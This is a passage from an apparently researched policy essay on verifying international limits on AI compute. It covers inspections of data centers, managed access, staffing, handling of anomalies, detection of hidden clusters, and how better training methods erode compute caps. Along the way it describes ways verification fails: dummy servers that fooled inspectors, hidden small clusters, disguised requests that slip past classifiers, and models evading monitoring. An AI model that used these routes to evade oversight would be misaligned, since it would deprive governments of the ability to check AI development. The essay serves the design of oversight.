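| Network design | Cable schedules and tracing | Inspectors see the full map only in a reading room |
| Customers | Labels, screens and asset databases | Covered labels; code numbers in place of names |
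| Security weaknesses | Camera positions, lock types, firmware versions | Escorts; separate inspectors for separate systems |

How much each secret matters depends on the site. NVIDIA has published the designs of its latest racks and trays, so photographs of them would reveal little, but a company that designs its own accelerators has more to protect. Between states, the most serious concern is probably that inspections would expose security weaknesses. A hostile intelligence agency could use a list of firmware versions to identify known flaws to exploit, and a saboteur could use a tour of the power supply to choose which transformer to attack.

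Fear of such exposure can make an honest operator look guilty. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in part because he feared that they would reveal the system protecting his regime and open it to foreign attack. A data center operator might likewise refuse to open a room because it holds military computers, even if it holds no undeclared accelerators. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends that states keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites to avoid this problem.

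### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of an inspection protect its secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to part of a site. The host must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it conceals is unrelated to a violation.

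That last obligation matters most in a data center, because any room that inspectors cannot enter is the obvious place to hide undeclared accelerators. If the operator of the example facility closes one room, inspectors could measure the power and coolant going in. A room drawing 20 kilowatts cannot be running a 132-kilowatt rack at anything near full power. If the room draws 2 megawatts, the operator needs to offer more evidence, such as letting one agreed inspector look inside. The same applies to covers on individual machines, since an accelerator card can fit inside an ordinary server.

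The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons relied on detailed procedures. The 1991 treaty had a verification protocol of about 500 pages. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the host could cover the warheads on a missile while inspectors counted them. An AI agreement could similarly fix the number of visits, the routes through each building and the number of trays that inspectors may open, which would limit their chances to look for secrets. But if each site had its own quota, an operator would know after the last visit that no more were coming that year. A single quota for all of a country's sites, with some visits held back until December, would leave every operator unsure whether it would be inspected again.

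Mixed teams also help, because nobody examines equipment alone. A team could include inspectors from the verifying state and a neutral state, accompanied by the operator's staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, points to practices from other industries, such as the "clean teams" that companies use when planning a merger. Members of these teams see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also divide the work so that each sees only part of the operation. In the example facility, the inspectors tracing cables would not need to see firmware, and neither they nor the firmware inspectors would need customers' names.

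Inspectors' tools pose a greater risk to the operator's secrets than what the inspectors see. A device that connects to a compute tray to issue a challenge could also copy model weights or plant malicious code. Before the test, the operator can reduce this risk by removing the tray's five drives and cutting its power to clear the accelerators' working memory. The inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the operator pick one to take apart and another for the test. The device used in the test would then stay on site under both sides' seals, because the operator could not be sure that it had been wiped.

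*Verification for International AI Governance* notes that negotiators would still have to adapt covers and measurements to AI hardware. The exact rules should come from trial inspections at a cooperative site, where the operator's security staff try to work out what the inspectors could have learned.

### Deployable now, or not yet feasible?

Ansari rates physical inspection of data centers "currently deployable", but also notes that Brundage and colleagues consider their highest level of assurance, which includes physical inspections, not yet feasible. Both judgments can be right because they concern different depths of checking.

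Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety and security. The last column of the table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and evidence | What could still escape | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus the company's statements | Any intentional concealment | Already |
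| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, interviews, reproduced tests | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Tampered hardware or monitors | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware attestation, destructive tests, unannounced visits by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

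The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden jobs at a company doing its best to deceive them. That would require trustworthy records of how the company uses its accelerators, but inspectors cannot yet confirm that the chips producing those records are unmodified.

Ansari's rating covers a much simpler task. Inspectors can enter the example facility today, count its racks, test a sample of accelerators and look for undeclared rooms. That would be enough to enforce a cap on the number of chips with reasonable confidence, but a rule between rival states on training would require something close to AAL-4. A "deployable" rating is also little evidence of quality, since the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors during a physical inspection.

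### How many people would a full visit take?

No published estimate covers a full inspection of a site as large as the example facility, so the table gives a rough one. It assumes that inspectors work in pairs and get six productive hours a day, with the rest taken up by security checks and escorts. The sample of 300 accelerators is enough to detect a 1% diversion with 95% confidence.

| Task | Assumption | Inspector-days |
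|---|---|---|
| Compare rooms, feeders and pipes with the drawings | Four people for three days | 12 |
| Count, identify and seal 1,390 racks | 5 minutes each | 39 |
| Remove and test trays for 300 sampled accelerators | 300 trays, 45 minutes each | 75 |
| Photograph boards and read firmware | 30 trays, 2 hours each | 20 |
| Trace cables that leave the building | 500 cables, 10 minutes each | 28 |
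| Open servers declared to have no accelerators | 300 servers, 10 minutes each | 17 |
| Check meters, cameras and spare parts | Four people for three days | 12 |
| Reconcile records and write the report | Ten people for two days | 20 |
| **Total** | | **223** |

A team of 20 would need just over 11 working days. The total depends most on the time per tray, falling to about 180 inspector-days if each test takes 20 minutes and rising to about 300 if each takes 90. Testing all 25,000 trays at 45 minutes each would take 6,250 inspector-days, or more than a year for the same team. This is why *Verification for International AI Governance* considers frequent inspection of every chip infeasible. It would reserve physical inspections for an initial check of each site, rechecks after maintenance or a challenge, and random samples.

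If an inspector-day costs $1,500 including travel, the full visit would cost about $335,000. That is more than 100 times Grunewald's figure of $3,000 per inspection, which would pay for counting the servers and looking more closely at a few. Grunewald's figures also imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, which would make the example facility's accelerators worth $5 billion. The full visit would still cost less than 0.01% of that.

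Finding enough inspectors would be harder than paying for the visits. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill about 200 facilities of this size, and one full visit a year to each would take about 45,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spent 120 days a year in the field, the inspectorate would need about 375 inspectors, nearly four times the OPCW's number. The actual need would be higher, because chips are spread over many smaller sites and a small site needs almost as large a sample as a big one.

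### Recruitment and pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

The pay gap matters less for physical inspection than it might appear from these figures. Most of the work in the table needs electricians, network technicians and people who repair servers, and these jobs do not pay $1 million a year. An inspectorate would need AI engineers mainly to design tests, judge unusual results and update procedures as AI changes, which it does on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Hiring 20 of these engineers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which governments regulating an industry of this size can afford. An international body may be limited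 more by its fixed pay scales than by its budget.

Protecting secrets makes recruitment harder. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. They acknowledge that there are few experts, so recent employees might work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers stricter limits for people who examine code or models, including a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. Few engineers would accept such a ban without compensation, so the agreement should provide for paying them while it lasts.

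### From an anomaly to a finding

Wasil and colleagues list the handling of possible violations as an open question for any international AI institution. Suppose inspectors at the example facility test 300 random trays, and the four accelerators in one of them fail to sign the challenge. It may be a loose cable. But if the tray is a dummy, one in a sample of 300 suggests roughly 80 more among the site's 25,000. The agreement should set out in advance what happens next:

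1. **Repeat check.** Another pair of inspectors tests the same tray that day with a different device, while the tray stays in view.
2. **Wider access.** If it fails again, inspectors test the other 17 trays in the rack and a new random sample from the same delivery. Nothing leaves the hall until they finish.
3. **Technical explanation.** The operator explains the fault and supplies evidence, such as repair logs, camera footage and the failed part.
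4. **Finding.** The inspectors report the facts, the operator's reply and their own confidence. Governments then decide whether to declare a violation and how to respond.

Response deadlines need care because an operator could continue a violation while preparing its answer. When the European Commission sends a model provider preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond. In that time, 1,000 diverted accelerators could complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU rules also allow interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A data center agreement could give the operator three weeks to answer if it stopped work in the affected hall and allowed a recount within days.

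If the explanation involves a secret, the two sides could ask an agreed expert to examine the evidence in a closed facility and report only yes or no, as *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests for disputes about code and models. If the operator refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do, with independent arbitration if the two sides disagree. Without that rule, an operator could easily avoid a bad result by refusing access.

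False alarms can ruin such a system even if everyone is honest. Suppose an automatic trigger tests each site's power readings once a day and wrongly reports training on 0.1% of days, the false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for their day-long test. With 100 sites, that makes about 37 false alarms a year. If the trigger also catches one site cheating each year, only one alarm in 38 is real, and inspectors will come to expect that they will find nothing. Operators will also complain, with some reason, that the visits are harassment.

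Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce false alarms to about one every 27 years, but only if the errors were independent. A harmless job with the same rhythm as training might run all week and set off the detector every day. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence where possible, such as network traffic after a power alarm.

Inspectors who accept excuses too easily can let real violations pass. If they have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion but accept an innocent explanation four times out of five, the chance of a finding is only 19%. An operator could prepare its excuse before moving any equipment. The agreement should therefore list the common faults and the evidence required for each, and leave a case open when that evidence is missing. The inspectorate should also keep a record of each site's explanations. For example, an operator that blames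 failed accelerators for missing responses in March, June and September should be able to show inspectors those accelerators, stored in a locked cage.

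## What would inspection of declared equipment miss?

Suppose the team of 20 inspects the example facility and finds all 100,000 accelerators in their racks and every cable matching the drawings. The operator could still be running other accelerators in an undeclared building, or using the declared ones for a forbidden job. It could also be obeying a limit that no longer restrains anyone because training methods have improved. Inspecting the same equipment more thoroughly would do little about any of these problems.

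### What outsiders can see of a large site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much a verifier could learn without entering a building. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI estimated the campus's computing capacity from satellite images and public documents.

The researchers counted the cooling units at each building, estimated how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated the power of the computers inside. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts of computers.

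They then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghost images of the fans, which means they were turning. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's database, also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with a combined capacity of 170 megawatts.

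Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so the researchers inferred the chip models from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use. They estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). With the same relative uncertainty, an outside estimate for the example facility would run from 44,000 to 174,000 accelerators. That range is narrow enough to show that the site matters, but far too wide to enforce a cap.

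Outside observation can still expose a false claim. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images suggested it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Construction is also slow enough to give a verifier time to react. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first sign of a working building.

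These methods work less well for a site that someone is trying to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the group's public tracking covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. Much of the rest is probably unstudied rather than secret. But a covert project would avoid the sources Epoch AI uses to find sites, which its *Methodology* lists as company announcements, news, other databases and social media. Even ordinary facilities are hard to count. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

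How easily an undeclared data center could be hidden depends mostly on its size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the huge chillers at large sites are hard to hide. But a cluster of 1,000 accelerators needs only about 2.2 megawatts, a nineteenth of the capacity of Horinger's first working building. It could fit in a factory, or in a building like those in the North zone that Epoch AI reasonably left out. Under the earlier assumptions about GB300 racks, it would still reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

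### Following the chips and the people

A verifier can also start from the factories' output and subtract every chip it has found:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips confirmed destroyed

Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger accounts for about 11% of them, so a verifier would have to find some 800,000 more. The verifier could not use the Horinger estimate to check for diversion, because that estimate assumes Huawei's chips went where its sales and building schedule suggest. The satellite images would look the same if Huawei had secretly sent 20,000 of the chips elsewhere, so somebody would have to count them on site.

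A verifier can check a chip maker's reports against its suppliers' records. Accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if memory makers shipped enough for a million accelerators and the chip maker reported 900,000, the verifier would know to ask about the other 100,000. A shortage of this memory limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

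This accounting works better for future chips than for those already sold through resellers. It also has to be extremely accurate, because a 1% error in the worldwide count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough to fill the example facility twice.

Electricity records could narrow the search for undeclared data centers. A grid operator would notice a 220-megawatt customer, but a 2.2-megawatt load looks like an ordinary factory's, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records. In a rival state, the government may also control the utility that supplies the data.

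In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

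The number of people who know the secret makes a large difference. If each of k insiders has an independent chance p of reporting the project within a year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing a secret project in a year, a project with 200 insiders has an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 has an 18% chance. The real chances may be lower, because a government would pick loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear for this reason. Automation would make whistleblowing less effective, because a project that needs fewer researchers has fewer potential informants. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

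A tip is useful only if someone can follow it up. Scher suggests using international search warrants and short-notice inspections to do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections anywhere in a member state, but no member has ever requested one.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each source would work against hidden clusters of different sizes.

| Source | 100,000 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators | 16 accelerators |
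|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good | Poor without a tip | None |
| Electricity records | Good, unless the site generates its own power | Poor | None |
| Production and sales records | Good for new chips | Only with near-perfect records | None |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Good | Fair | Mostly luck |

Scher considers clusters with less computing capacity than eight H100s effectively undetectable. According to research he cites, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less capacity than that.

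The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10²², the level at which the treaty requires approval. An agreement would have to tolerate some small violations and focus on preventing anyone from combining many small clusters into a large one. Scher notes that it might therefore ban research into training across scattered sites.

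### Permitted racks, forbidden jobs

The same rack of accelerators can train a model or answer users' requests (inference), depending on the software it runs. To answer a request, an accelerator multiplies long lists of numbers by the model's weights. In training, it does the same multiplication, compares the result with the desired one, and calculates how to adjust each weight, mostly through more multiplication. Cottier and Bye note that the servers Huawei describes at Horinger are primarily for large-model training and inference.

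Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows a model's initial training on text, makes the distinction even less clear. The model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users' requests. A site permitted only to answer requests could therefore produce millions of attempts for a training run elsewhere without changing any of its equipment.

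A forbidden job would also be a small part of the site's work. With GB300 racks, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 139,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the example facility's monthly capacity. An inventory would not reveal it, so the verifier needs records of how the operator allocated compute, supported by taps and repeated jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three.

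Remote customers make this harder, because the operator may not know who is running a job. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Chinese AI companies have relied on NVIDIA chips rented in data centers just outside China, smuggled NVIDIA chips, and training data generated by American models. An inspector at one of those data centers could find every licensed chip in its proper place without learning who was using it. The US government and American AI companies moved to close off all three sources in November 2026.

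The best available answer is to require operators to check their customers' identities, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme or something similar to learn how China uses compute. The operator would record who owns each customer, who pays and how many chip-hours the customer uses. The verifier would have to combine these records across sites, because a customer could rent 200 accelerators at each of five facilities through five shell companies. A company that the operator controls could still pass these checks by lying about its work.

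If an agreement restricts AI research, a user could break it without training a model, by having a permitted model design experiments and write their code. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to scan requests and answers for such work. But users can disguise their requests, and scanning inspires confidence only if it covers nearly every cluster that could run a capable model. He also considers restricting chips to approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record.

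### Limits that better methods outgrow

A limit on training compute is useful only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December, gives new evidence about this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

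The example facility could perform 10²⁶ operations in under six days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need about 19 months, which gives inspectors and informants time to find it. If better methods cut the number of operations needed to a ninth, the same cluster would finish in about two months.

The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ is 100 times lower than 10²⁶. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of improvement. If a forbidden capability takes C operations today, the limit is L, and methods become g times as efficient each year, then:

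years until the limit fails = log(C/L) ÷ log(g)

With C at 10²⁶ and L at 10²⁴, the limit would last about four years if efficiency tripled each year, and two years if it rose tenfold each year.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One reply points out that it covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the most capable may have used more. If the first dangerous model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since improved threefold, matching it would still take 10²⁶.

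Another reason for caution about the formula is that it assumes new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little at small scale and much more at large scale. Scher adds that ideas often work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so a covert group would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster to test them. Compute limits would therefore probably stay effective for longer than the formula implies, but nobody has shown how much longer.

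Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would apply to more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that even a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks estimated that the leading models use about 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many strong models need far fewer, which weakens the argument that a 10²⁵ limit is needlessly low.

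Another option is to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied with evidence that this measure misses a lot. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead base limits on a combination of tests of finished models, the models' ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. A verifier would need access to models and company records to check any of these measures, and visits to data halls would not provide that access.

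The draft treaty would try to stop algorithmic progress by restricting research, and Scher examines whether anyone could verify compliance with those restrictions. Of the 28 mechanisms he lists, only five concern the use of declared chips. In one that he considers especially valuable, inspectors or their automated tools would review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for undisclosed methods. A covert team might still develop a new method on eight hidden H100s, but this review would make it hard to train a model with that method on a large declared cluster.

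That review cannot detect research in a secret data center or stop the team from training there. Scher would add automated reviews of research code for declared companies, and he again proposes using informants and intelligence to find covert projects. He expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even after a large reduction, a compute limit would still become less effective over time, though more slowly, so an agreement should set a date for reviewing its thresholds.

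### Closing a site or letting it run

These gaps affect the choice between shutting down declared data centers and letting them run under rules.

A shut-down site is much easier to inspect than a running one. At the example facility, inspectors would test the accelerators before technicians disconnected the feeders, drained the coolant loops and sealed the halls. A single extra rack barely changes the load of a running site, but it would be obvious in a closed building that uses electricity only for lights and alarms. With no failed accelerators to replace, nobody would have an innocent reason to break a seal. The verifier would not need to see any customer's data or re-run any job.

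The disconnected accelerators would still be worth stealing, probably more so than before, because they would earn nothing where they were, so the verifier would have to keep watching the gates and checking samples. The operator could also leave the agreement, reconnect the power and exceed the treaty's training limit the same day. Removing the switches that connect the racks and storing them elsewhere under both sides' seals would delay this somewhat, because the racks could not work together without them.

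| | Closed site | Site running under rules |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must establish | Accelerators are present and have no power | Accelerators are present and every large job is permitted |
| Equipment needed | Seals, cameras, simple power meters | The same, plus taps and trusted computers to re-run jobs |
| Remote customers | None | Identity checks and usage records |
| Better training methods | No effect while the site is closed | Limits need regular revision |
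| Hidden sites elsewhere | Still a threat; stolen chips gain value | Still a threat |
| Main cost | Loss of all the site's services | Monitoring, and risk to the operator's secrets |

If the example facility were shut down, its $5 billion worth of accelerators would lose value while idle, and everyone who depended on the site would lose its services. Governments would probably accept that only if they were badly frightened. Letting sites run would preserve most of the benefits, but it depends on network taps and auditing computers that engineers have not yet demonstrated at this scale.

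Governments can combine the two policies. If they needed an agreement quickly, they could close most large sites and keep a few running for essential services, with inspectors living next to the open sites. The world has roughly 200 facilities' worth of chips, so if 10 facilities' worth stayed in use, engineers would have to fit taps to only 5% of the total. Each closed site could reopen once its monitors had passed a trial that both sides accepted.
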